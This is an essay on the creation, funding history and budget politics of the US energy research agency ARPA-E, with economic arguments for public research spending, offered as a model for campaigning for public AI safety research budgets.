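# Campaigning for public energy research budgets: the creation and record of ARPA-E, and its use as a model for AI safety research funding

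## How the United States decides what to spend on energy research

The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E) is a small agency inside the US Department of Energy. It pays universities, companies and laboratories to work for a few years on energy technologies that industry finds too risky to finance alone. Its designers copied DARPA, the defense research agency founded in 1958. Congress authorized ARPA-E in 2007 and first funded it in 2009. By August 2026 it had put more than $4.2 billion into over 1,700 projects, as Hiar reported in *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (2026).

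ARPA-E is the clearest result of a campaign by scientists, business leaders and foundations, who from 2005 onwards pressed the federal government to spend far more on energy research. People who want public budgets for AI safety research (work on making AI systems reliable, controllable and testable for dangerous behavior) would have to get through the same budget process, so the campaign's record also helps in judging their chances.

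### The stages of research and who pays for them

Energy research ranges from work with no product in view to building full-size plants. In basic science, researchers study how materials, chemical reactions or plasmas behave. In applied research, they ask whether such findings could make a better battery or reactor fuel. In development, engineers build prototypes, test them and work out how to manufacture them. Demonstration means building the technology at or near commercial scale to learn what it costs and whether it keeps running.

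Energy projects cost much more as they move from research to demonstration. In its first call for proposals, reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2009), ARPA-E expected most awards to fall between $2 million and $5 million. Under a 2024 law, two projects to demonstrate small nuclear reactors got $400 million each.

Different parts of the Energy Department pay for different stages. The Office of Science covers the basic end, in universities and in the national laboratories, which the department owns and contractors mostly run. Separate offices for renewables, nuclear power, fossil fuels and the electricity grid pay for most of the applied work. ARPA-E has its own line in the budget, because the 2007 law required its funding to stay separate from the rest of the department's. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*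 (2026) gives these amounts, in millions of dollars:

| Account | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 request | FY2026 enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 8,240 | 7,092 | 8,250 |
| Energy efficiency and renewables | 3,460 | 888 | 1,950 |
| Nuclear energy | 1,685 | 1,370 | 1,685 |
| Fossil energy | 865 | 595 | 580 |
| Electricity | 280 | 193 | 235 |
| ARPA-E | 460 | 200 | 350 |

These accounts include some money that is not for research, such as grants in the renewables account to insulate poor people's homes. Even with that money included, they are a minor part of the department's budget. More than half of its $49.1 billion for FY2026 went to the agency that looks after nuclear warheads and naval reactors, and less than one percent went to ARPA-E.

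Companies also pay for energy research, but the utilities that sell most Americans their power pay for very little of it. Hausman (2023), in *Principles for Public Investment in Climate-Responsible Energy Innovation*, cites a finding that utilities spent 0.1 percent of net revenue on research in 2013, compared with about 3 percent for all industries. Economists generally expect firms to underinvest in research because they pay the whole cost and capture only part of the benefit, and Hausman also blames the way states regulate utilities.

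Investors tend to invest late in a technology's development, and the gap before they do is called the "valley of death". ARPA-E's first call for proposals divided this gap into two phases. In the first, nobody knows whether a technology that works in a laboratory could work outside one. In the second, it evidently could, but too many risks remain for industry to pay for the final stages of development. ARPA-E's founders intended its grants to get projects through both phases.

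### One budget line through a year

The government's fiscal year (FY) starts on 1 October and is named after the calendar year in which it ends, so FY2026 began on 1 October 2025. ARPA-E's budget for that year shows how the process works and how little it depends on the president's initial budget request.

The president begins the process with a budget request, which Congress may ignore. In May 2025 President Trump proposed sharp cuts across energy research. He requested $200 million for ARPA-E, less than half of its $460 million budget for FY2025.

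The request then goes to the House and Senate appropriations committees, which divide the total among their subcommittees. ARPA-E's money comes from the Energy and Water Development bill, which also funds river dredging, dams and nuclear weapons, all under one ceiling. The House ceiling for FY2027 was $58.5 billion, and the House Appropriations Committee reserved $35 billion of it for defense (*Committee Approves FY27 Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act*). A campaigner who wants another $100 million for ARPA-E is therefore asking a subcommittee chairman to take it from something else in the same bill, most likely a nondefense program.

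For FY2026, the House subcommittee proposed $350 million for ARPA-E on 14 July 2025, according to Hill Heat's *Markup of FY26 Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Bill* (2025). Three days later the full committee approved the bill 35–27 along party lines. Axios (2025) reported that the majority rejected a series of Democratic amendments over five hours. Senate appropriators drafted a bill with $414 million for ARPA-E. In December, the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) expected no formal committee vote on the Senate draft before the two chambers began negotiating.

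By then the fiscal year had started without a budget, and the government was running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally keeps agencies at the previous year's rate. President Trump signed the appropriation on 23 January 2026, nearly four months late. It gave ARPA-E $350 million, the same as the House figure. That was 75 percent more than the president had requested and 24 percent less than the agency had received the year before.

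The FY2027 round has followed a similar path from a lower starting point. In April 2026, the president again asked for $200 million. The House committee proposed $300 million, according to the Congressional Research Service, at a meeting held on 20 May (Hill Heat, *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Energy and Water Development*, 2026). E&E News' *House Energy-Water bill backs nuclear and AI, cuts renewables* called the House bill an "opening proposal" because any final version needs votes from both parties to pass the Senate. Senate appropriators were still stuck in late July (Picon, *Energy, enviro spending work teeters in the Senate*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its own bill on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began.

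Before researchers can receive money from a signed appropriation, the White House budget office must release it to the department in portions, a step called apportionment. The department then passes the money to the office concerned, which signs awards and pays them out as the work proceeds.

The budget office can attach conditions at the first of these steps. OpenOMB's *Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations* reproduces one such release for FY2026, which included $82.8 million for the second quarter. The department could commit that money only in line with a spending plan agreed with the budget office. Officials can also stall. When the executive withholds money that Congress has appropriated, this is called impoundment.

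The department can sometimes end an award even after signing it. Congress was concerned enough about this to include a limit in the FY2026 law. The department may not end an award on the ground that it "no longer effectuates program goals or agency priorities", wording highlighted by the EFI Foundation, an energy think tank.

### Permission without money

All of this concerns appropriations, the laws that supply money. A program normally first needs an authorization, a law that creates it and permits spending up to some amount. The two are easy to confuse, partly because politicians announce both with a dollar figure. An authorization alone provides no money to hire a director and staff or to award grants.

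ARPA-E was authorized but unfunded for its first year and a half. In August 2007 Congress authorized $300 million for the agency for FY2008, but appropriated none of it. The Bush administration requested no money for FY2009 and, according to the Congressional Research Service, took no steps to start operations. Congress first funded ARPA-E in early 2009, with $400 million from the economic stimulus law and $15 million from the regular budget.

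The gap between authorization and appropriation appeared again in 2022. The CHIPS and Science Act authorized $174 billion for science and technology and named ARPA-E among the programs to receive an increase, but it appropriated none of that money, as Hausman pointed out at the time. ARPA-E's actual budget was lower in FY2026 than in FY2025.

Congress also sometimes pays for energy programs through large one-off laws outside the annual cycle, as it did with the stimulus. Between FY2020 and FY2025 such laws gave the Energy Department $105.2 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations* (2026). That is more than two years of its regular budget. Most of the money came from the infrastructure law of 2021 and the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, and a modest part of it was for research. Hausman put research and demonstration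 projects in the infrastructure law at a little over $20 billion, with most of that law's money going to physical works. Congress can also cancel one-off money before it is spent, as it did in July 2025 with whatever the department had not yet committed from the 2022 law.

### Where spending stood in 2005

Federal funding for energy research was low when the campaigners of 2005 began. *Department of Energy* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, tracks the department's budget for renewable, fossil and nuclear energy research. In constant dollars, that budget fell from about $5.5 billion in FY1978 to $793 million in FY2005, a decline of more than 85 percent. The figures include demonstration projects but not basic science.

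Oil prices explain most of the rise and fall in the energy research budget. They doubled in 1974 and again between 1978 and 1980, and Congress funded research on alternatives. When oil became cheap in the mid-1980s, the research budget fell too. In later testimony, GAO again linked the generous funding of the late 1970s to tight oil supplies.

The country's dependence on foreign oil did not fall with the research budget. Imports rose from 40.5 percent of US crude supply in 1980 to 65.5 percent in 2005, so if Congress had set research budgets according to dependence, they should have risen. Congress seems to have responded to alarm instead. This made it harder to argue for research on long-term grounds, but it also made 2005 a good year to start, because the price of crude had more than doubled again, and gasoline had passed $3 a gallon by August 2006.

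GAO's figures are not directly comparable with those from other sources. Gallagher and Anadon, two academics who keep a database of the department's research budgets back to 1978, use 2020 dollars and broader categories. In *Climate Policy Databases* (2025), they put the FY2026 request at $2.9 billion and describe that as roughly the level of the early 2000s. This is more than three times GAO's figure for 2005. Some of the difference is inflation, and the rest is presumably scope. GAO's three categories do not include energy efficiency, for example.

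The size of a cut also depends on what counts as energy research. By Gallagher and Anadon's figures, the FY2026 request would have halved the FY2025 budget of $5.8 billion. Including the basic science that the department does for energy makes the same request a 40 percent cut, from $7.8 billion to $4.7 billion. Both figures are correct, but a campaigner who quotes one should say whether it includes basic science.

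### Who does the campaigning

Several groups try to influence these budgets. Scientific academies lend authority. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, proposed ARPA-E and have since evaluated it twice. Chief executives can get meetings that professors can't, and in 2010 a group of them formed the American Energy Innovation Council to ask for bigger energy research budgets. Think tanks write the proposals, and foundations fund much of the writing. Members of Congress are both targets of the campaign and participants in it. GAO did its 2006 study because two House Democrats, Bart Gordon and Michael Honda, asked for it.

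The law treats these people's work as either general advocacy or lobbying. General advocacy makes the case for a policy, as Hausman did when she proposed tripling federal energy research over ten years. Lobbying asks legislators to support or oppose a particular bill, for instance by urging senators to raise ARPA-E's funding in the FY2027 Energy and Water bill. The distinction matters most to foundations, because tax law restricts what they may spend on lobbying.

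### Timeline, 2005 to 2026

- 2005: The National Academies proposed ARPA-E in the report *Rising Above the Gathering Storm*.
- August 2007: Congress authorized the agency but supplied no money.
- February 2009: The stimulus law gave ARPA-E its first $400 million.
- April 2009: President Obama announced the agency's launch, and it opened its first call for proposals.
- 2010: Business leaders formed the American Energy Innovation Council.
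- 2017: President Trump proposed closing ARPA-E, and Congress kept it open.
- December 2020: Congress ordered a new National Academies review in the Energy Act of 2020.
- August 2022: The CHIPS and Science Act authorized larger ARPA-E budgets without funding them.
- January 2026: ARPA-E received $350 million for FY2026, down from $460 million.
- August 2026: The National Academies published their second review and strongly endorsed the agency.
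- November 2026: The Senate Appropriations Committee released its FY2027 energy bill.

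## Arguing for more public research and choosing how much to ask for

Campaigners who wanted Congress to spend more on energy research had to explain why companies would not do the work themselves and name a sum. Economists have a well-developed explanation for why companies do too little research. They know far less about how much a government should spend, and the sums campaigners proposed came largely from comparisons.

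### Why companies do too little

When a company invents a better battery, much of the benefit goes to competitors, who study it and build related products, and to customers, who get cheaper storage. Economists call these benefits to others spillovers. Patents slow spillovers but don't prevent them, and Hausman notes that a company can help its rivals just by showing that an idea works.

Inventors of clean technology also aren't paid for the pollution they prevent. Hausman cites estimates that greenhouse gases from the US energy sector do $1 trillion of damage a year. Patients are willing to pay a drug company for a better treatment, and a weapons maker can sell to the Pentagon. But electricity from a clean plant works no better than electricity from a dirty one, so few customers will pay extra for it.

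Energy projects also tie up a lot of money for a long time. According to the American Energy Innovation Council's *A Business Plan for America's Energy Future* (2010), a new generation of microwave technology might cost $10 million to develop, and a new source of electricity several billion. Power plants last 50 years or more, so utilities seldom need a new one, while an inventor's patent expires after 20 years. Venture capital firms mostly avoid energy. In 2019 they invested $1 billion in US energy companies, compared with about $20 billion in health care and $70 billion in information technology, according to *Energizing America* (Sivaram, Cunliff and colleagues, 2020). High cost alone is a weak argument for a subsidy, since investors readily finance offshore oil fields. The argument is stronger when investors also expect others to get much of the benefit.

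A small example puts these pieces together. Suppose a firm can spend $10 million on a project that has a one-in-five chance of success.

| Who gains | If the project succeeds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| The firm, in profit | $30 million | $6 million |
| Competitors and customers | $45 million | $9 million |
| The public, in avoided pollution | $15 million | $3 million |
| Society as a whole | $90 million | $18 million |

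The firm would have to spend $10 million to earn an expected $6 million, so it declines, even though society would gain $18 million from the project. A grant of a little over $4 million would make the project profitable for the firm. If the gains arrive only after ten years and investors want 10 percent a year, the firm's $6 million is worth just $2.3 million today, and the grant has to be much larger. The project is still worth doing for society, because its $18 million is worth $13.4 million today at a discount rate of 3 percent.

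If the firm could instead keep $60 million of the $90 million, its expected profit would be $12 million and it would go ahead without help. A grant would then replace the firm's own money, which economists call crowding out. An official cannot easily tell from an application whether a firm would go ahead without a grant, so the case for public research depends on evidence about what grants change.

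### Would a carbon price do the job better?

Hausman treats carbon pricing and research funding as complements, though many economists would rather tax pollution than subsidize research. Hausman's reason is that the spillovers to competitors and customers would remain even with a carbon price. A carbon price makes polluters pay for their emissions, which lets the inventor of a clean technology charge more for it. In the example, even a price that passed the whole $15 million of avoided damage to the firm would raise its expected earnings only to $9 million, still short of the cost.

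She also acknowledges that research can do only so much without a carbon price or regulation. New energy sources have historically added to old ones instead of replacing them. People kept burning wood after they adopted coal, and shale gas displaced some coal but increased gas use so much that emissions rose overall. Campaigners who promise that research alone will cut emissions are therefore promising too much.

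A related objection is that technologies get cheaper mainly because people build a lot of them, so the money should go to deployment. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 24 percent with each doubling of cumulative production. Sivaram and colleagues reply that this pattern hides the role of research, which they call the most important driver of solar's cost reductions between 1980 and 2012. They say manufacturers' learning from production itself played only a small part. But they also report that economies of scale became important after 2001, and factories grow large only if someone is buying the panels. The solar record seems to me better evidence for funding both research and deployment than for putting research first.

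The campaign put research first more for political reasons than for economic ones. In 2009 the House passed a bill to cap greenhouse gases and trade permits for them, but the Senate did not. Research had supporters in both parties, and some economists accept it as a second-best policy for this reason.

### The request for $16 billion

In 2010 the American Energy Innovation Council, whose members included Bill Gates and the head of General Electric, asked for $16 billion a year. It put current spending at about $5 billion, a figure that includes basic energy science and fusion. The council published a model budget to reach within five years, in millions of 2005 dollars:

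| Program | 2010 | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic energy science | 1,468 | 2,600 |
| Nuclear fission | 464 | 1,000 |
| Nuclear fusion | 382 | 400 |
| Energy efficiency | 844 | 2,100 |
| Renewables | 891 | 2,400 |
| Fossil energy | 577 | 1,300 |
| Electricity grid and storage | 143 | 1,200 |
| ARPA-E | 0 | 1,000 |
| Subtotal | 4,769 | 12,000 |
| New Energy Challenge Program | none | 2,000 |
| Clean Energy Deployment Administration | none | 2,000 |
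| Total | 4,769 | 16,000 |

The council described its $16 billion request as roughly a tripling of spending. Existing kinds of program would grow about two and a half times, to $12 billion. The other $4 billion, a quarter of the request, was for work other than research in the ordinary sense. It would fund two new institutions, one to build the first full-size plants of a new type and one to help finance deployment.

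The council's baseline of $5.1 billion for FY2011 is roughly consistent with that year's budget request. The Belfer Center's *DOE FY 2011 Budget Request for ERD3* lists $3.9 billion for applied energy programs and $1.8 billion for basic energy science, a total of $5.7 billion. Most of the difference is presumably inflation since 2005. With the same adjustment, the council's $16 billion was closer to $18 billion in FY2011 dollars.

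Besides adding up program needs, the council compared energy with other industries and the United States with other countries. It wrote that these perspectives "all point to roughly the same total". They do so only if one chooses the comparisons carefully. The council calculated that $16 billion would be 1.5 percent of US energy sales, which implies sales of about $1.07 trillion. It also published the share of sales that other industries spend on research. Applying those shares to the same energy sales gives very different budgets:

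| Benchmark | Implied annual budget |
|---|---|
| Federal energy research at its late-1970s peak | $7 billion to $8 billion |
| The council's 1.5 percent of energy sales | $16 billion |
| Car industry, 2.4 percent of sales | $26 billion |
| Computers and electronics, 7.9 percent | $84 billion |
| Aerospace and defense, 11.5 percent | $123 billion |
| Pharmaceuticals, 18.7 percent | $200 billion |

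The peak figure comes from the National Science Foundation, which defines energy research more strictly than the council did. Even allowing for that, a campaigner could have used these benchmarks to defend almost any amount from $8 billion up.

The council's comparison with other industries also used private research budgets to justify a public one. Its chart puts energy research at 0.3 percent of sales, or about $3 billion, which is less than the government alone was spending, so the chart must show mostly companies' own money. It is also unclear why energy should resemble pharmaceuticals. A new drug is largely the product of research, whereas much of the price of gasoline pays for crude oil.

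The council also listed what other experts had asked for. A presidential science panel in 1997 and a national energy commission in 2005 had recommended doubling the budget. A University of California analysis in 2006 recommended five to ten times as much, and more than 30 Nobel laureates had asked the president for $15 billion a year. The multiples are based on different years and definitions, but the council probably listed them together to make a threefold increase look moderate, and they had that effect.

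The American Energy Innovation Council's *Catalyzing American Ingenuity* (2011) kept the threefold target but stretched it over a decade. It asked for at least $300 million a year for ARPA-E, down from the $1 billion the business leaders had requested in 2010. It also proposed raising the money from the energy sector, for instance through a charge on electricity sales or a share of drilling royalties, so that research would no longer depend on annual appropriations.

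### Can the government choose projects?

By 2011 the council was answering critics who thought the government could not spend such sums well. Their favorite example became Solyndra, a solar manufacturer that went bankrupt after receiving a federal loan guarantee. Sivaram and colleagues respond that the loan program as a whole made money. That is a fair answer to the charge of waste, but it doesn't show whether the loans brought about any innovation, because borrowers who would have found private money anyway also repay.

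Like the critics, Hausman sees no evidence that governments are good at picking winning technologies, and she warns that a few very large projects would tempt companies to capture the selection process. She proposes letting technical experts choose many risky projects, stop those that miss their milestones and judge the portfolio as a whole. In her view, officials have been too cautious if every project succeeds.

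The campaigners disagree about how widely to spread the money. The council wanted it concentrated in a few centers, each with $150 million to $250 million a year, and complained that the department scattered funds across dozens of laboratories and universities. Sivaram and colleagues favor wide distribution, partly because members of Congress support programs that spend money in their districts. They admit that this sometimes leads to poor choices but think a lasting coalition justifies them. I find their view of Congress more realistic, but following their approach means accepting from the start that politics will influence some funding choices.

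### Tripling again, to $25 billion

In 2020, Sivaram and colleagues started from a larger base, counting $8.9 billion of federal spending on energy research, development and demonstration in FY2020, including basic science. Agencies outside the Energy Department, such as NASA and the Defense Department, accounted for about a fifth of that. They proposed raising the total to $11.8 billion in FY2022 and $25 billion by FY2026.

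They built the figure up from the needs of ten fields, including clean fuels, industrial emissions and removing carbon dioxide from the air. They offered two outside checks. One was a study that found the benefits of a tenfold increase over the 2010 budget, from $2.1 billion to $21 billion, would exceed the costs. Adjusted for inflation, $21 billion becomes $25 billion, which matches their figure. But the council had counted $4.8 billion for 2010, so the study's $2.1 billion must cover a narrower set of programs, and the two totals don't measure the same thing.

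The other check was a comparison with China. A budget of $25 billion would be about 0.1 percent of US GDP, close to China's share in 2017 and well above the US share of 0.04 percent. However, China's figure includes research by state-owned companies, while the US figure excludes company research. The choice of comparison again matters greatly. At the peak of the Apollo program, the US government spent ten times as large a share of GDP on space research as it now spends on energy research. Matching that share would take about $100 billion a year.

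Reaching $25 billion on schedule would require growth of about 19 percent a year. Hausman's tripling would take between eleven and twelve years at 10 percent annual growth above inflation.

Training scientists takes years, so increasing funding on the faster schedule might mainly raise salaries or pay for weaker projects. Popp (2015), in *Using Scientific Publications to Evaluate Government R&D Spending*, tested this with data from several countries on biofuels, energy efficiency, solar and wind. An extra $1 million of public funding led to one or two additional publications, some as much as ten years later. He found no sign that larger budgets produced fewer papers per dollar. Other researchers cited the additional papers less, which is some evidence that they were of lower quality.

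Some of the money does go to higher salaries. In *Do Cash Windfalls Affect Wages?*, Howell and Brown found that research grants to small firms raised the pay of existing staff, especially those who had worked there longest. The firms also hired more people. Because the grants were small compared with the market for scientists, we can infer little from this result about how a national tripling would affect wages.

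Critics of rapid growth usually point to the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research. Congress doubled the institutes' budget between 1998 and 2003, then let it shrink in real terms until 2007. Universities that had hired researchers and started projects had to cut both. Sivaram and colleagues blame the decline rather than the speed of the increase. They also note that the 2009 stimulus tripled the Department of Energy's solar research budget at once, and that an independent review in 2014 judged the money well spent.

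Their diagnosis of the medical case is plausible, but it doesn't help a campaigner much, because no Congress can bind the next one to keep a budget high, as the energy cuts of the 1980s showed. The faster a budget grows, the more people a later cut would put out of work. So Hausman's slower schedule looks safer to me, even though it delays the benefits.

### What public research has returned

The Energy Department's programs have gone through many official reviews, including the National Academies' 2001 report *Energy Research at DOE: Was It Worth It?* The American Energy Innovation Council drew mainly management lessons from these reviews, such as using peer review, tolerating failure and shutting down projects that miss their milestones. It is difficult for reviews like these to establish what would have happened without the money. The 2014 solar review, for example, covered a program under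 which the price of solar power fell steeply, but by then China dominated panel manufacturing and costs were falling worldwide.

Grants to small companies allow a much cleaner test. The department's Small Business Innovation Research program awards first-stage grants of $150,000 and second-stage grants of about $1 million. Officials rank the applicants in each competition and fund those above a cutoff. Firms just above the cutoff should closely resemble those just below it, apart from the grant. In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) compared the two groups using applications from 1995 to 2013.

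A first-stage grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), reported a rise from 10 to 19 percent. Patents and revenue also rose, and the effects were stronger in firms that were short of cash. The grants therefore seem to have attracted private money rather than crowding it out. The National Academies cite Howell's estimate that the program spends between $150,000 and $1.5 million for each additional patent.

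The second-stage grants did much worse. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, her NBER summary of the research, Howell reports that they had no measurable effect except a small one on patents. Almost 40 percent of first-stage winners never applied for the larger grant. Her findings support making many small, early grants. They provide no evidence for the most expensive items in the campaigners' budgets, though results from $1 million grants are a poor guide to funding power plants that cost billions.

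According to Howell's slides for the National Academies, an older study of 367 winners and 90 rejected applicants to the small-business program (Wallsten 2000) found that the grants crowded out the firms' own research spending and had no measurable effect on employment. Howell's comparison of firms near the funding cutoff deserves more weight, because firms far apart in the rankings probably differ in quality as well as in funding. *The causal effects of R&D grants*, which tested a similar European program, also used a cutoff and also found that winners invested more and attracted more private money.

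Crowding out may also depend on the period. Popp found in earlier work that government energy research replaced private research during the 1970s and complemented it afterwards. A likely explanation is that high oil prices had already given companies a strong reason to do the research. If so, public money adds least when energy prices are high, which is also when Congress is most willing to spend it.

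Howell measured only what happened to the firms that applied. Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, looked for effects on everyone else. Only some states add their own money to the department's small-business grants, so similar federal awards lead to different amounts of research. They used these differences to estimate that for every patent by a grant recipient, other inventors produce three more. About 60 percent of those spillovers stay in the United States. Many occur in fields quite different from the one the grant was for, so a company would have trouble charging for them. This is the best direct evidence for the first step of the economic argument, though patents vary enormously in value.

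The largest estimates of the return on public research come from studies of the whole economy. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) examined the major postwar changes in research appropriations at five federal agencies, including the Energy Department. They tried to isolate changes that businesses had not anticipated and that had no other link to growth. Productivity rose slowly after an increase in nondefense research, and the effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. They found no clear effect from defense research.

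In their latest version, from December 2025, they put the return on nondefense research at 140 to 210 percent. The accumulated stock of nondefense research has averaged 3.9 percent of GDP, and they estimate that a 1 percent larger stock raises output by about 0.06 percent. In an economy of $100, an extra 3.9 cents of research would then add about 6 cents of output a year, or roughly $1.50 for each extra dollar of research.

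Such a high estimate calls for some caution. The first version of *The Returns to Government R&D* gave a range of 150 to 300 percent, so the estimate depends on the method. Private research spending rose only slightly after the nondefense increases, though even a small rise counts against crowding out. Most of the additional money went to NASA, followed by the National Institutes of Health, so the result is weak evidence for energy research in particular, even though it is good evidence for public research in general.

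*The Social Returns to Public R&D*, by Fieldhouse and Mertens, estimates that fully funding the increases promised in the CHIPS and Science Act would raise US productivity by 0.2 to 0.4 percent after seven years or more. Campaigners can use this estimate to show Congress how much productivity the country would forgo by leaving those increases unfunded.

This research doesn't establish how much to ask for. An average return of 150 percent suggests that the government was spending too little, but it doesn't show what the last billion dollars of a tripled budget would earn. Hausman acknowledges that evidence on the best level of funding is limited. She still proposes tripling the budget, arguing that the case for some increase is strong and that the United States has spent a comparable share of its GDP before.

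## From a 2005 report to the first grants: getting ARPA-E into law and funded

ARPA-E began as one of twenty proposals in a 2005 report on American competitiveness. The first grants came four years later. Congress took almost two years to create the agency and then left it without money for another year and a half.

### How the proposal came about

In February 2005 the councils of the National Academy of Sciences and the National Academy of Engineering discussed their worry that American science was weakening and that the country would lose good jobs as a result. They arranged a planning meeting for 11 May, where Lamar Alexander, the Republican chairman of a Senate energy subcommittee, was one of the speakers. He was preparing hearings on how to keep American science ahead, and he asked for a committee of experts to tell Congress what to do. On 27 May Alexander and Jeff Bingaman, a Democrat,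 put the request in writing. Sherwood Boehlert and Bart Gordon, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House science committee, then sent their own letter. The Academies paid for the study themselves, according to the preface of *Rising Above the Gathering Storm* (2007), the book version of the committee's report.

The study therefore had a request from both parties in both chambers, though the scientists had gone some way towards arranging it.

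Norman Augustine, the retired head of the defense company Lockheed Martin, chaired the committee of twenty. Its members included the heads of Intel, DuPont and ExxonMobil, the president of Yale, and Steven Chu, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who ran the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. About a third were chief executives, a third leaders in education and a third prominent scientists. Laser Focus World's *NAS Report sounds education alarm* described this mix as new for an Academies study.

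Five groups of outside experts, totaling 66 people, suggested priorities in August, and the committee released its report on 12 October, only weeks after its first meeting. Congress had asked for the top ten actions, but the committee proposed twenty, from scholarships for science teachers to tax credits for research. Augustine put the cost of the whole package at about $10 billion a year, according to *National Academies Report Receives Senate and House Hearings* (2005), from the American Institute of Physics (AIP) science policy news service. When Gordon pressed him on where the money would come from, Augustine said the committee believed Congress could find it. Gordon warned him that with such an answer "we're not going to get this done".

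ARPA-E was the fifth of the committee's six proposed actions on research. The committee wanted a small agency with no laboratories of its own. It asked for $300 million in the first year, rising to $1 billion a year after five or six years, when the agency's effectiveness would be reviewed. The National Academies published no calculation for the sum, only one sentence saying that the committee had considered the budgets of other new research programs and the importance of the task.

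The report was about competitiveness, but it proposed an energy agency. Augustine told Congress that people innovate best when they are trying to solve a specific problem, and that energy would make "a good centerpiece" for the wider effort to strengthen physics, mathematics and engineering.

This was also the only one of the twenty actions that the committee did not support unanimously. Lee Raymond of ExxonMobil, its only member from the energy industry, dissented. A box in the report explained the view he shared, that companies and venture capitalists already fund anything with a reasonable chance of commercial use. On this view, a new federal program would compete with them for scarce scientists, and officials rather than the market would choose technologies. Other critics liked the Energy Department's existing research and feared that ARPA-E would take money from it.

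In a hearing briefing published in the House Committee on Science's *Should Congress Establish "ARPA-E," the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy?* (2006), congressional staff wrote that the committee behind the 2005 report had taken no outside advice or testimony on ARPA-E and that at least one of its members had supported the idea reluctantly. The first claim seems to conflict with the box, which summarizes views the committee said it had heard. Still, nobody disputed that the committee had spent little time on the idea.

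### The failed attempt of 2006

President Bush quickly adopted part of the report. In his State of the Union speech in early 2006, he announced a ten-year plan to double the combined budgets of three agencies that fund basic science, including the Energy Department's Office of Science. His FY2007 budget request raised the Office of Science's funding by 14 percent but included nothing for ARPA-E. From then on, ARPA-E's supporters in Congress had to explain why it should not have to wait for the Office of Science increase, which the same report had ranked higher.

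Two-thirds of the Senate, with equal numbers from each party, signed on to legislation based on the report. Gordon feared that a single bill of that kind would go to seven committees in the House and get lost, so he split the parts that concerned the science committee into three bills, one of them only for ARPA-E. That let one committee handle all three, but it also separated ARPA-E, the most disputed proposal, from the popular ones on teachers and basic research.

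Boehlert, who chaired the science committee, held a hearing on ARPA-E on 9 March 2006 and called himself "an open-minded skeptic". He thought the energy market had plenty of new technology but too little demand for it. Carmakers, for example, already knew how to build more efficient cars but weren't using the technology. He expected ARPA-E's inventions to go unused too until the government changed the market or oil became dangerously expensive. David Mowery, an economist at Berkeley, agreed that demand mattered most and suggested fuel economy standards and a carbon tax, neither of which was within the committee's power.

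Judy Biggert, who chaired the energy subcommittee, asked whether ARPA-E was "a solution in search of a problem". She pointed out that Congress had already copied DARPA once, at the Department of Homeland Security, with poor results. She also said DARPA had turned down scientists in her district who had found a cheap way to make titanium powder. It gave them a little money only after they had raised private capital and built a pilot plant.

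The most damaging exchange came when Boehlert asked the witnesses whether they would still want ARPA-E if Congress took its budget from the Office of Science. AIP's *Science Committee Discusses New Agency for Energy R&D* (2006) described their answer as "resoundingly negative". Chu noted that more basic research was the Academies' first priority for research funding. Frank Fernandez, a former director of DARPA, thought it better to fund one program properly than to underfund two. Gordon called Boehlert's question the wrong one and said the real choice was between energy research and things like missile defense or tax cuts. That was a reasonable statement of national priorities, but the subcommittee that would have to fund ARPA-E controls the Office of Science's budget, not missile defense or taxes.

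By June the proposal was "in limbo", according to Physics Today's *Politicians skeptical about need for ARPA-E* (2006). Gordon then tried in committee to add ARPA-E to a broader energy research bill, but his amendment failed on a voice vote. Boehlert preferred to send the idea back to the Academies for a fuller study by people who knew more about energy. In AIP's *Disagreement in House Science Committee Over ARPA-Energy Proposal* (2006), Gordon replies that another year of thinking would bring the country no closer to solving its energy problems. The House passed a bill ordering the study in the fall, but the Senate did not act on it.

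### The administration's objections

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2006, and Gordon took over the science committee. On 10 January 2007 he introduced a new ARPA-E bill, H.R. 364. It authorized $300 million for FY2008, rising to $915 million in FY2013, and gave the agency the goal of cutting US energy imports by 20 percent within ten years.

That spring Samuel Bodman, the energy secretary, and John Marburger, the president's science adviser, wrote to the leaders of the House and Senate committees. Bodman and Marburger supported the "conceptual goals" of ARPA-E but objected to almost everything about how it would work. AIP's *ARPA-E Gains Momentum* (2007) quotes the letter at length.

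They were "strongly opposed" to new bureaucracy in the department. Supporters answered that ARPA-E would have few staff and few layers of management. They also said the existing offices could not do the job, because the Office of Science was too far from applications and the applied offices mostly paid for small improvements. Biggert had asked in 2006 why Congress should not fix those offices instead. The supporters' best answer came from DARPA's history. Van Atta (2007), in *Energy Research and the "DARPA Model"*, recalled that President Eisenhower created that agency because the armed services' own research had failed to respond to the Soviet threat. He kept it separate from them so that it could work differently.

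Bodman and Marburger also feared that ARPA-E would take money from basic research. Supporters had no good reply. Chu shared the concern and had told Congress it was critical that ARPA-E not endanger the Office of Science. Gordon hoped to ease the problem by having ARPA-E recover some of its money from successful projects, so that Congress could think of it partly as a revolving fund. "Don't you wish we had a little bit of the Internet?" he asked at a hearing in April, reproduced in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Establishing the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E)* (2007). He expected the witnesses to dislike the idea. Even if it worked, repayments would arrive years after the agency needed its first budgets.

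The third objection was that a defense model might not suit energy. DARPA develops technology for a department that will buy it and often cares little about price, whereas ARPA-E's inventions would have to compete with coal and gasoline for private customers. Bodman had suggested copying In-Q-Tel, a venture capital fund that the CIA set up to invest in technology companies, but this had the same flaw because In-Q-Tel also backs products mainly for government use.

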